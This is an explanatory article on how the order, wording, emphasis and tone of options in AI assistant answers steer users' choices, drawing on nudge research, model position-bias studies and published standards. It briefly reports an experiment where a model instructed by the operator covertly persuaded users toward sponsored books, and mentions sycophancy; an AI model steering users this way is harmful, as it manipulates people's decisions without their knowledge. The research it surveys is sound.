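# Presenting options neutrally in AI assistant answers: order, wording and emphasis

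## How the presentation of options can change a choice

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to compare options such as insurance plans, laptops, treatments and places to live. The order of the options in the answer, the words used to describe them and the space given to each can change which one a person picks, even when every statement in the answer is true. Behavioural scientists have long studied the same problem in menus, forms and letters, and they call the arrangement and description of options "choice architecture". Research on AI assistants is much newer, and it has an added complication because the model sometimes chooses on the person's behalf.

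Suppose a user asks for a comparison of three (invented) health plans. The deductible is what the patient pays each year before the plan starts to pay. The assistant replies:

> Alder costs $310 a month with a $3,000 deductible, and 88% of local doctors accept it. Birch costs $390 with a $1,500 deductible, and 90% accept it. Cedar costs $470 with a $500 deductible, and 93% accept it.

An assistant could tilt this answer toward Birch without saying anything false, through any of five channels. A channel is a feature of presentation that can influence the choice.

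- Order is the place of each option in the list. "The plans are Birch, Alder and Cedar" puts Birch in front.
- Default-like marking is wording or placement that makes one option the one to take unless the user objects, though nothing is preselected. "I'll work out your yearly costs with Birch, unless you'd rather see Alder or Cedar."
- Attribute wording is the choice of words for a fact about an option. "90% of local doctors accept Birch; 12% turn Alder away" describes one plan by its good side and the other by its bad side, which psychologists call attribute framing.
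- Space is the number of words, reasons and details each option gets. "Birch costs $390 a month, or $4,680 a year, and once you have paid the first $1,500 of your bills the plan starts to pay" is asymmetric elaboration if Alder and Cedar keep their short sentences.
- Tone is the warmth or coolness of the language. "Birch comes in at a comfortable $390 a month, and Cedar will set you back $470."

The steering effect is the change, in percentage points, in the share of people who pick an option when only its presentation changes. If 40 of every 100 readers pick Birch from the plain answer and 46 of every 100 pick it when it is listed first, listing it first has a steering effect of 6 points. This is a net figure, so if moving Birch up makes ten readers switch to it and ten others switch away, the steering effect is zero even though twenty people chose differently.

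A swap test compares two versions of an answer that differ only in that the options have swapped one presentation feature, such as position. For instance, one version lists Birch first and Alder second, and the other lists Alder first. If Birch's share of the choices differs between the versions by more than chance would produce, the swapped feature influences the choice.

### Where a presentation comes from

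The most direct source of influence is the operator, the company that builds an assistant into its product and writes the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles had been secretly designated as sponsored. Without any influence, about 20% of participants should pick a sponsored book. When a chat assistant placed the sponsored books first in its carousel and kept their original descriptions, 26.8% picked one. When the model was instructed to persuade people toward the sponsored books, 61.2% picked one.

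That 34-point jump can't be attributed to wording, emphasis or argument alone, because the model was free to combine them. It does show how much one operator instruction can affect people's choices. People in the persuasion groups were also no less satisfied with their books. When offered a dollar instead, they kept the book about as often as the other participants did, so a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that an answer did not steer them.

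An assistant that searches the web before answering is also exposed to the order and wording of what it reads. If an insurer's page calls Birch "our most popular plan", the model has that phrase in its context when it writes. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that language models are swayed by spin in researchers' accounts of their own results. In the paper's own experiments, adding one line to a product page, such as "This product is a best seller!", changed which product a model bought. Both findings make it likely, though they don't prove, that a seller's phrasing reaches the user.

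Developers tune assistants partly on people's ratings of answers, which is known to encourage sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) suggest that sycophancy may be one reason the models they studied followed suggestions so readily, but they did not test this hypothesis.

Chance can also change the order of options, because assistants usually generate text with some randomness. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* describes a test by Rand Fishkin of SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, in which 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews each returned the same list of brands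 in under 1% of repeated runs, and the same list in the same order came back in under 0.1%. The models chose which brands to list in that test. With three fixed plans, only six orders are possible, so repeats would be far more common, but the user still would not control which order appeared.

A seller's phrasing, a habit from training or a random draw can each favour one option, even if nobody at the operator wants it to win. Steering therefore doesn't require intent, and it can happen even when the assistant's instructions favour no option. An assistant also has to present the options in some way, though whether any presentation is neutral is a separate question.

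### When a person chooses and when a model chooses

In the e-book experiment, a person chooses after reading an answer, while in other studies the model itself chooses from the options it is given, as a shopping agent does. The published numbers look alike, so it is easy to apply a result from one kind of study to the other by mistake.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues tested AI models and people on the same kind of choice. They built 50 pairs of similar products from a simulated online shop and sometimes added a persuasive line to one of the two product pages. Seventeen models chose which product to put in the cart, and 30 people made 50 such choices each. Order shifted the people's choices by 4 points, and the added lines shifted them by 9.9 points. Order, price, ratings and added lines shifted the models' choices by varying amounts, in some cases by 90 points or more.

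A model can be more easily swayed than people by one nudge and less easily by another, so no constant factor converts between human and model results. Cherep, Maes and Singh used a game in which players choose among baskets of prizes and spend points to see what is inside. Marking a basket as the default raised the share of people who took it from 51% to 88%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the share rose from 33% to 99%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro ended at around 90%, about the same as people. When the game suggested another basket after the player had already picked one, 34% of people took the suggestion. Most models took it more often than that, but Gemini 1.5 Flash did so only 13% of the time and o3-Mini 15%. Developers have since replaced all these models, which is another reason not to rely on the exact figures.

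Some of the mismatch between people and models is easy to understand. Someone choosing among three health plans may have a doctor to keep, an insurer to avoid and limited patience for reading. A model has only the text, and in the main shopping experiment the text contained nothing about the user's preferences, so a small cue could settle a close call. People also differ from one another, so a cue that sways only the undecided changes a few choices in every hundred. Repeated runs of one model tend to come out alike, especially at the low-randomness settings that both research teams used for most or all of their models, so a slight shift toward one option can change the choice in nearly all of the runs.

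The two kinds of study also concern different stages of the process. Position bias is a model's tendency to pick or rank an option by its place in the input, so it concerns how an assistant handles the material it reads. Only a study with people can measure how many users pick the plan at the top of the finished answer, because that depends on the users.

### Choice architecture and the dispute over its size

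The older research is the obvious place to look for typical effect sizes in people. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised choice architecture with their 2008 book *Nudge*. They use "nudge" to mean a change in how a choice is set up that predictably shifts behaviour while leaving every option open. Moving Birch to the top of the list would be a nudge.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants and found an average effect of d = 0.45, which later articles quote as 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results spread. By a common conversion for yes-or-no choices, d = 0.43 would raise Birch's share from a third of choosers to slightly more than half, which would be a very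 large effect for reordering a list.

Journals are more likely to publish positive results than null ones, so an average of published studies overstates the effect. Mertens and colleagues had found a moderate bias of this kind but did not correct their headline figure for it. Six months later the same journal published two replies. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) re-analysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using a method that averages over many models of publication bias and gives more weight to those that predict the data best. The average fell to d = 0.04, with a 95% credible interval from 0 to 0.14. On the same rough conversion, Birch would rise from 33% to 35%.

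It is easy to read too much into the title of Maier and colleagues' paper. Across all the data, the evidence favoured neither an average effect nor its absence. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.11 and the evidence weakly favoured an effect. The evidence also differed by type of nudge. There was strong evidence against an average effect of changing the information people get about their options, a class much broader than attribute framing. The evidence was inconclusive for changes to the structure of the options, the class that includes defaults.

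In the other reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) put more stress on how much the effects vary. They tried three corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. If publication bias is severe, they noted, the average would be 0.08 and 95% of effects would fall between about −0.92 and 1.08, so some nudges would work very well and others would backfire badly. They were generally pessimistic about nudges but named defaults as one of the few exceptions.

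Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to both replies. Of the published estimates, 91% are positive. The corrected averages are near zero because they are based on the assumption that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve, which implies many unpublished negative results. A lopsided distribution, with most nudges doing almost nothing and a few doing a lot, would also fit the published record. Replication Index uses a method without the bell-curve assumption and estimates an average of d = 0.37 among the positive results, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. The objection to the symmetry assumption is sound, but the 0.37 is less useful to someone writing an answer, because it applies to nudges that have already had positive results, and nobody knows beforehand which ones will.

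The cleanest evidence comes from sets of trials with no missing results. DellaVigna and Linos obtained the full record of 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, from two *nudge units*, which are teams that test behavioural ideas for governments. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, the average nudge in those trials raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. Broader syntheses show a similar pattern. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and training in decision skills, and the average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, again with a lot of unexplained variation. The most defensible summary is that effects are small on average but vary widely.

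### Reading a single study

A large effect from one published experiment will probably shrink when someone repeats it. Preregistration, in which researchers commit to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, helps reduce this overestimation. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of d = 0.23 for preregistered nudge studies, about half the headline figure. But a small average is not a reason to dismiss a particular effect. The same review describes a default that researchers tried on 11 groups of participants. It worked in ten, with effects from about 0.2 to 0.9. In another study, patients who received a prescheduled colonoscopy appointment turned up less often than patients who had to book their own.

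The units of an effect size are also worth checking. The largest effect in the Mertens data, d = 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Replication Index found that the way the researchers measured the entrée had inflated d. Everyone who cleared the plate got the same maximum score, which reduced the standard deviation. The effect was about 0.80 when measured by calories over the whole meal. Effects reported in percentage points avoid this problem because they aren't divided by the standard deviation.

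The best guide to the effect of an assistant's answer is a study with the same channel, the same kind of chooser and a similar task, but the uncertainty matters as much as the estimate. Salvi and colleagues found that sponsored books did 4.4 points better at the front of a chat carousel than near the top of an ordinary search page, a difference that was not statistically significant. Based on the standard errors, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 10, so the result does not show that the chat format makes no difference.

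## Deciding what counts as a neutral answer

Two people can disagree about whether an answer is neutral because one counts the words each option gets and the other checks whether users end up with the right plan. The instruction "present the options neutrally" could mean either, so a writer or judge has to pick a standard before asking whether an answer meets it.

### Four standards

Leaving out Cedar, the invented health plans used earlier are Alder and Birch. Alder costs $310 a month with a $3,000 deductible, and 88% of local doctors accept it. Birch costs $390 a month with a $1,500 deductible, and 90% accept it. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes each plan pays every bill above its deductible. Alder's premiums come to $3,720 a year and Birch's to $4,680, so Birch costs $960 more before any medical bills. Someone with $2,460 of medical bills pays $6,180 in total under either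 plan. Below that amount of bills Alder is cheaper, and above it Birch is cheaper by up to $540.

*Equal treatment* is a standard for the text of an answer, which must give the same facts about each option, in the same units and sequence, at similar length and in a similar tone. The plain description above meets this standard, but "88% of local doctors accept Alder, but 10% turn Birch away" doesn't, because it reports acceptances for one plan and refusals for the other. Equal treatment is the easiest standard to apply because anyone can check it by reading the answer, but it doesn't measure how the answer influences users. Alder still comes first in the plain description, and some users may pick it for that reason. The standard also doesn't settle which facts to include. Stating the deductible for each plan treats the plans equally, yet it draws attention to a point on which Birch is better.

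An answer meets the *swap standard* if a swap test finds no steering effect on people's choices. If Birch gets 50% of the choices when listed second and 54% when listed first, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, the answer fails, even if its wording is balanced. Checking this requires a test with people who choose between the options, and the result applies only to the people tested. Order might strongly affect people buying their first plan but not insurance brokers. The standard also doesn't measure accuracy, so an answer that gives the wrong price for Birch could pass and still mislead its readers.

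Under the *informed-choice standard*, a neutral answer leads users to the option they would pick if they understood all the relevant facts and had time to think. Someone who expects $600 of medical bills would probably pick Alder and save $960. Someone with expensive treatment ahead would probably pick Birch. This standard is the closest to what users want from advice, but the assistant has to predict the fully informed choice because nobody can observe it. A developer who favours one option could defend almost any bias towards it as a prediction. More fundamentally, if people partly form their preferences while reading, the order in which they learn the facts could affect even their fully informed choice.

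The *stated-criteria standard* avoids that guesswork by ranking the options on what the user has asked for. If a user says "I want the lowest monthly payment", Alder ranks first, and a judge can check the ranking against the conversation. But people leave things out, and they often ask for something that only approximates what they want. A user who asks for a low monthly payment may want to spend as little as possible on healthcare overall. Two criteria can also fail to produce a ranking if the user doesn't say how much each matters. For a user who wants "something cheap that lots of doctors take", Alder is better on monthly price, but Birch is better by two points on doctors.

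### A case where the standards conflict

Suppose a user writes, "I want the lowest monthly payment. I'm having knee surgery in March. Which plan should I get?" The surgery will cost far more than $3,000, so the user will pay $6,720 over the year with Alder and $6,180 with Birch.

Alder better meets the stated criterion because its monthly payment is $80 lower. An informed user would probably choose Birch, since most people who ask for a low payment are trying to save money, but this is a guess. A user who can't afford another $80 a month, but whose hospital accepts instalments, might sensibly choose Alder even knowing all the facts. Under equal treatment, the assistant can give the yearly total for both plans but can't recommend either.

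The swap standard has little bearing on the main question here, because it only catches things a writer could switch between the plans, such as which comes first or which gets the warmer adjective. Moving "$540 cheaper over the year" from Birch to Alder would make the answer false, so the test doesn't apply to it. The test does catch a bare "I'd go with Birch", because a writer could say the same about either plan. A recommendation that consists of its reasons is therefore much easier to defend than one given without reasons.

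A sensible reply would be:

> Alder has the lower monthly payment, at $310 against $390 for Birch. But with the surgery, you would pay about $6,720 over the year with Alder and $6,180 with Birch. Birch is the cheaper plan if you can manage the extra $80 a month.

This reply answers the user's question, adds a fact they seem to have overlooked and leaves the decision to them. It doesn't treat the options equally, because it ends with a conditional case for Birch.

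### Whether any answer can be neutral

Thaler and Sunstein argue in *Nudge* that a neutral design often doesn't exist. Their best-known example is a school cafeteria, where the manager has to put some food at the front of the line and children tend to take more of whatever is there. Similarly, an assistant comparing Alder and Birch has to put one plan first, and it has to describe the doctors as the 90% who accept Birch, the 10% who don't, or both in some order. If order and wording influence choices, any answer will lead to different choices than some other answer the assistant could have written. There is also no neutral baseline to compare these answers with, because every description of the plans needs some order and wording.

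The argument depends on how much order and wording influence people, which varies. A patient whose surgeon accepts only Birch will pick Birch from either list. It also doesn't follow that all answers are equally biased. In the e-book experiment, every version of the shop had to list its books in some order, but sponsored books did far better when the operator told the assistant to promote them.

An assistant can also control which option an unavoidable effect favours. For example, if six in every 100 users take whichever plan comes first and the other 94 split evenly, always listing Birch first gives it 53 choices and Alder 47. If the assistant randomises the order for each user, the plans average 50 each. This is fair to the insurers, but position still decides the plan for those six people. Sorting by the user's own criterion helps them more. If they asked for the lowest monthly payment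 and the assistant lists Alder first for that reason, they get the plan that best fits their request.

If the user has named several criteria, sorting the options by one of them may give that one extra weight. A short label such as "listed by monthly price" at least lets the user see how the options were ordered. Similarly, wording can be balanced by giving both figures, as in "90% of local doctors accept Birch and 10% do not," although one figure still has to come first.

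An assistant cannot present options without influencing the user at all, so neutrality can't require that. But the assistant still has to choose among the possible influences, and some are much easier to justify to the user than others.

### What readers infer from wording

In their 2006 paper *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie questioned whether everyone who responds to wording is making a mistake. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each implies the other, as "90% accept" and "10% do not accept" do. They are informationally equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Because speakers usually have reasons for their words, many logically equivalent descriptions are not informationally equivalent.

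In one experiment, participants had a full cup of water and an empty one, and poured half the water from the full cup into the other. The researchers then asked them for either the "half-full" or the "half-empty" cup. Both cups held the same amount, but participants who heard "half-empty" tended to choose the cup that had started full. Listeners can therefore learn something about the cup's history from the phrase, as well as its contents.

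A listener can make the same kind of inference about a health plan called Birch. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an adviser who knows the area says "90% of doctors accept Birch" eight times in ten when 90% is high for the area, and three times in ten when it is low. The rest of the time, the adviser says "10% turn it away". A listener who starts with no idea whether 90% is high or low, and hears the positive version, should put the probability that it is high at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. After the negative version, the probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7), or about 22%. A listener who likes Birch more after the positive version is therefore reasoning well. People can likewise read a default as advice.

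A reader told that "12% turn Alder away" may infer that 12% is a lot. With an AI assistant, that inference is sound only if the facts affect the wording. If the model took the phrase from a rival insurer's page, or produced it by chance, the reader gets a warning that nobody intended. If the model used the phrase because 12% is a lot, the hint is accurate, but the reader can't check it. The assistant would do better to state the comparison outright, for example "88% accept Alder, and the local average is 93%".

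Some psychologists explain attribute framing by what people infer about the speaker. Others argue that favourable words bring favourable associations to mind, whoever is speaking. A swap test can't separate the two explanations. A steering effect is evidence that presentation changed choices, but finding out whether the choosers reasoned badly takes a different experiment.

Treating options equally can also convey information, because describing them in two matched sentences suggests that the choice is close. That would mislead the patient facing knee surgery, even though both sentences are true.

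### What is lost when an assistant holds back

An assistant that has worked out the $540 difference but replies only with matched sentences leaves patients to redo the calculation, and some won't manage it. If 30 more patients in every 100 would take Birch after seeing the totals, omitting the totals costs those 30 people $16,200 between them. Omitting them doesn't guarantee less steering either, because people who can't tell the plans apart on their merits may be the most likely to pick whichever comes first.

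But there are good reasons for restraint. The assistant may have missed something, such as a surgeon who doesn't accept Birch, and a popular assistant could repeat the same mistake for thousands of people. Users may also not notice when advice serves someone else, as the satisfied buyers in the e-book experiment suggest.

These are mostly reasons to show the working. A user can check a yearly total and correct a wrong assumption, but can't do either if the answer is only "Birch is the better plan". The case for restraint is stronger when the answer depends on values, such as how much someone should pay to avoid the risk of a large bill, because calculation can't settle that.

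### Published standards for balanced text

Medicine has long dealt with this problem in patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that help people choose between treatments. In 2006, an international group of researchers published quality criteria for these aids, the International Patient Decision Aids Standards (IPDAS). The main criterion for balance is that an aid should show the good and bad features of the options in equal detail, with similar fonts, order and presentation of statistics. Under other criteria, an aid should use the same denominator and time period when giving the chances of an outcome for each option, and should give both sides of a probability, such as survival and death rates.

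These are mainly rules of equal treatment. The 2006 checklist also called for field tests of whether undecided patients consider the aid balanced. Their feedback is useful, but it is weaker evidence of balance than a swap test, because people may not notice what influenced them. IPDAS also has criteria for helping patients work out which features matter most to them, which is close to the stated-criteria standard.

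Decision aids are meant for choices in which more than one option is medically reasonable and the best one depends on the patient's preferences. The balance criteria suit those choices but are a poor guide when one option is plainly worse for the person asking.

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, describes a test of equal treatment in politics in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025). The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair asked for help with the same contentious topic from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair would score low if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points.

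Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Developers have since released newer models, so these scores are out of date. The comparison was also rough, because some models ran with their usual system prompts and others had none, and Anthropic had found that system prompts can noticeably change the results.

The method compares a model's answers to two different requests, while a user normally sees only one answer. A model can write a one-sided essay for each side and still score well. Like listing health plans in random order, this can be fair to both sides without giving any single reader a balanced answer. A separate measure in the same evaluation recorded how often replies acknowledged opposing views, and the highest figure was 46%, for Claude Opus 4.1.

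The result also depends on what the grader looks for. Anthropic points out that models would rarely pass if words like "although" had to appear in the same position in both replies, while a check of length alone would miss persuasive wording. Any measure of unequal coverage involves a similar choice of features. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the even-handedness grades, compared with 85% agreement among human raters in a similar exercise, but graders can agree and still miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair even though one reply seemed neutral and helpful but didn't engage with the request. A judge of product comparisons could make the same error with a bland answer that contains nothing useful about either product.

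### Published standards for advice

The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's description of how ChatGPT and its other models should behave, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as steering. The assistant should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, rather than equal space, and should avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists.

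In one example, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The approved reply gives advantages and drawbacks of each, then suggests adoption for someone who wants to give a dog a home and a breeder for someone with specific needs, such as a hypoallergenic dog. The rejected reply calls adoption "often considered the better choice" and argues only for that side. The approved reply bases its suggestions on criteria the user might have, which is a good model for answering questions that don't state any. But it also puts adoption first and opens by mentioning that adoption can save a life, which shows how hard complete neutrality would be.

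That version is no longer current. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026, and the company issued a larger revision on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The revision makes human agency one of five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

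The new text addresses the weakness of the informed-choice standard. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that tells the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences. The model may raise these points, but its guess about what the user will decide does not count as the user's decision. For the surgery patient, that supports mentioning the $540 and leaving the choice open. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases.

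These norms don't bind every product built on the models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity as a default that only explicit instructions can override. OpenAI promises not to intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but other companies that build on its models have more freedom. The 2025 Spec includes an example in which a developer tells the assistant to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Anthropic likewise lets companies that build on Claude set their own perspective, within its usage policy. Someone comparing health plans in an insurer's app therefore can't assume that the model developer's published standard applies.

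*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes more specific rules for advice. Under the draft, an assistant should give a recommendation if the user asks for one and has supplied enough context. It may also raise a consideration the user didn't mention, provided it does so openly and without pushing, and it has more reason to do so when the stakes are higher.

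In one worked example, an aide to a US senator needs to choose two or three health bills to prioritise. The senator wants bills that can pass and will be popular in her state. In Forethought's preferred reply, the assistant recommends bills on those criteria. It then flags a pandemic preparedness bill separately, admits that the bill probably doesn't score highest on either criterion, and explains why it might matter anyway. Raising the bill openly gives the aide a reason to accept or reject, which quietly moving it up the list or describing it more warmly would not.

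The draft is tentative. Its author spent a couple of days on it and compared preferred replies with existing assistants' replies, but did not test how either affected people's decisions. Even so, it offers the clearest published answer to cases like the knee surgery, which is to separate the user's criteria from the assistant's own concerns.

### When to recommend and when to stay balanced

An assistant should recommend an option when the user has asked for a recommendation or stated a criterion, and the facts favour one option clearly enough that a plausible error would not reverse the result. It should give its reason and say what would change the advice. It should stay balanced when the facts don't clearly favour one option, or when the choice depends on values the user hasn't expressed. If one question would settle the matter, it should ask it. When an important fact weighs against the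 user's criterion, the assistant should first answer by that criterion and then state the fact. If the assistant prefers an option, it should say so plainly so that the user can disagree, and never convey the preference only through order, wording or tone.

If a user writes only "Alder or Birch?", the assistant should describe both plans evenly, explain that they cost the same if the user has $2,460 of medical bills a year, and ask what bills the user expects. If the user says "about $600", the assistant should recommend Alder on cost, because Birch would be cheaper only if the bills exceeded that estimate by more than $1,860. If the user says "about $2,500", the plans' total costs differ by only $40, and the assistant should say that cost is no reason to prefer either plan.

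## Ordering the options

Even an assistant that recommends neither Alder nor Birch has to describe one of them first. An *order effect* is a steering effect that comes from an option's place in a list. Psychologists call it *primacy* when it favors early options and *recency* when it favors late ones. Both occur in people, and their size and direction depend on how long the list is, whether people read it or hear it, and how much they already know about the options. Language models also have order effects, which can determine which plan the assistant describes first.

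### Why early options gain in writing

Many people read down a list and take the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. Suppose each of three plans has a 50% chance of being good enough for a given reader. A satisficing reader takes the first plan half the time, the second a quarter of the time and the third an eighth of the time, and rejects all three in the remaining eighth. If a fifth of readers choose this way and the rest ignore order, moving a plan from third place to first raises the share of readers who choose it by 7.5 percentage points.

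Attention also falls as people move down a list. *The Power of Rankings* (Raluca Ursu, 2018) used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some visitors hotels in random order. Hotels near the top got more clicks, but position made no difference to which of the clicked hotels people booked. Position therefore mattered mainly because it affected which hotels people looked at. This effect should be weaker in a three-sentence answer than on a long page of hotels, because a user probably reads the whole answer.

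Readers may also take the order as a ranking. Search results and top-ten lists put the best item first, so a user may assume that the assistant prefers the first plan in an answer, even if it has no preference. A label such as "in no particular order" can correct this mistake, but it doesn't help a reader who stops after the first plan.

### Ballots and reading lists

Elections provide some of the best evidence on order, because some American states rotate or randomise the names on their ballots. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick examined 118 Ohio races from 1992 in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (1998). Order affected the vote in about half of them, nearly always helping the candidate listed first, and candidates did about 2.5 percentage points better on average when they were listed first.

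Individual contests vary a lot around this average. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai studied California, which sets the order of candidates using a randomly drawn alphabet before each statewide election. Their 2008 paper reported no clear effect on major-party candidates in general elections, where the ballot shows each candidate's party. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, everyone gained from being listed first, and order may have changed the winner in about 9% of the races. Darren Grant's *The ballot order effect is huge* (2017) found still larger effects in Texas. Moving from last to first raised a candidate's share of the vote by nearly ten percentage points in little-known contests, such as those for judges, but had little effect in a few well-known races.

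Voters seem to rely on order when they have little other information. If users do the same, listing Cedar first should have little effect on someone who wants the lowest monthly payment and more effect on someone who has never bought insurance.

Expertise in the general field doesn't remove the effect, though. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, emails economists a weekly list of new working papers. The order was effectively random when Daniel Feenberg, Ina Ganguli and colleagues studied it. In *It's Good to Be First* (2017), they found that the top paper got about 30% more views and downloads than it otherwise would have, and about 30% more citations over the next two years. The last paper also did somewhat better than the papers just above it. The NBER responded by shuffling the list separately for each recipient.

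That 30% is a relative increase, so it isn't comparable with the ballot figures. If a paper would normally attract 10 of every 100 readers, 30% more means 13, a gain of 3 percentage points. Economists can also open as many papers as they like, while someone buying health insurance picks one plan.

None of these studies used a chat answer. Together they suggest that listing an option first could give it an advantage of zero to about ten points, more likely near the low end for users who know what they want.

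### When the assistant speaks

Someone listening to a list can't look back at it. Each new option interrupts their thinking about the previous one, and the last is the freshest in memory when they answer. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin made this argument about surveys in 1987. They also tested a printed card that listed 13 desirable qualities in a child, and found that people picked a quality more often when it appeared early. Allyson Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues later analysed hundreds of experiments in telephone polls and found that answers tended to shift toward the option read out last, especially when the question was hard to follow.

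Later options don't always have an advantage when people encounter options one at a time. Cherep and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment, *Order in Choice*, in which participants tasted wines in sequence. Every sample was secretly the same wine, but the first of two samples had an advantage of around 30%.

A text answer that favours Alder may favour Cedar when a voice assistant reads it aloud. A developer who has measured order effects only on a screen doesn't know whether this will happen. If the device has a screen, showing the plans while reading them aloud removes most of the listener's need to remember them.

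### Position bias in models

A model has often read the options in some order, and ranked them or chosen one, before the user sees anything. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) measured the effect of this order, known as position bias, by asking twelve models to recommend one of five invented hotels. Each model made about 3,000 choices, with each hotel's place in the list, price, rating and other features randomised. A hotel's chance of being recommended was 2.1 percentage points lower in second place than in first, 2.4 points lower in third, 3.6 in fourth and 3.7 in fifth. If order had no effect, each place would get 20% of the recommendations, but these differences imply about 22% for the first and just under 19% for the last. Moving to the top raised a hotel's chance of being recommended about as much as cutting its price by $12 a night.

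Position had little effect on most of the twelve models tested, which ranged from small open-weight systems to Claude Fable 5. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had a first-place advantage of about 26 points. Across all the models, first place beat the average of the other four places by three points. If the models count equally, Gemini 2.0 Flash accounts for roughly two of those points, and the other eleven models average less than one. A developer therefore learns little from the pooled figure and needs to test the model they are using.

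Asking a model to explain its choice cannot replace that test. Baig and colleagues also collected the models' stated reasons, and at most 0.7% of them mentioned list position. Making the models give a reason before choosing did not solve the problem either, since it changed the estimated effects by no more than 0.8 points.

The two-product shopping experiment by Cherep and colleagues shows how much models can differ. The table gives the percentage-point change in a product's chance of being chosen when the model viewed it first. The second column covers pairs with equal ratings, and the third covers pairs with equal ratings and prices.

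| Chooser | Ordinary pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.0 | +92.7 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −2.1* | −5.1* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0* | −10.5 | −47.4 |
| GPT-4o Mini | −21.1* | −29.3 | −50.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | −53.6 | −42.7 |
| People | +4.0* | not tested | not tested |

\* Not statistically significant.

GPT-4.1 Nano almost always bought the product shown first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku strongly favoured the one shown later. In many models, the effect grew as the products became more alike. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no order effect when ratings and prices differed, but a very large one when they matched. Thirteen of the seventeen models were sensitive to order in the matched pairs, and most of those favoured the second product. Developers have replaced many of these models, but the pattern is a good reason to test with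 similar options, because a model that looks unbiased when one plan is clearly cheaper may still choose by position when two plans cost about the same.

The position a model favours can also depend on the quality of the options. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) gave three older models pairs and triples of résumés, and of paint colours for a child's room, sorted into four levels of quality. In pairs, the models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The switch came at different levels for different models. With résumés, Llama 3 8B favoured the first candidate in the top two levels, while GPT-4o-mini did so only in the top one. When given triples from one mediocre set of colours, GPT-4o-mini picked the middle colour every time.

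A developer therefore can't cancel position bias by always moving a plan down one place. That correction might reduce the bias when all three plans are good and increase it when all three are poor.

### Ties and lost preferences

A model that chooses between two plans by their position does the user little harm if it has no preference between them, but more harm if it would otherwise favour the other plan. Yin and colleagues separate the two cases using the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is.

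Suppose a model scores two plans, Alder at 5.0 and Birch at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever is listed first. At temperature zero, where there is almost no randomness, Alder wins 5.2 to 5.1 when it is first, and Birch wins 5.3 to 5.0 when it is first. Each plan wins once, so the results suggest no preference even though the model scores Birch higher.

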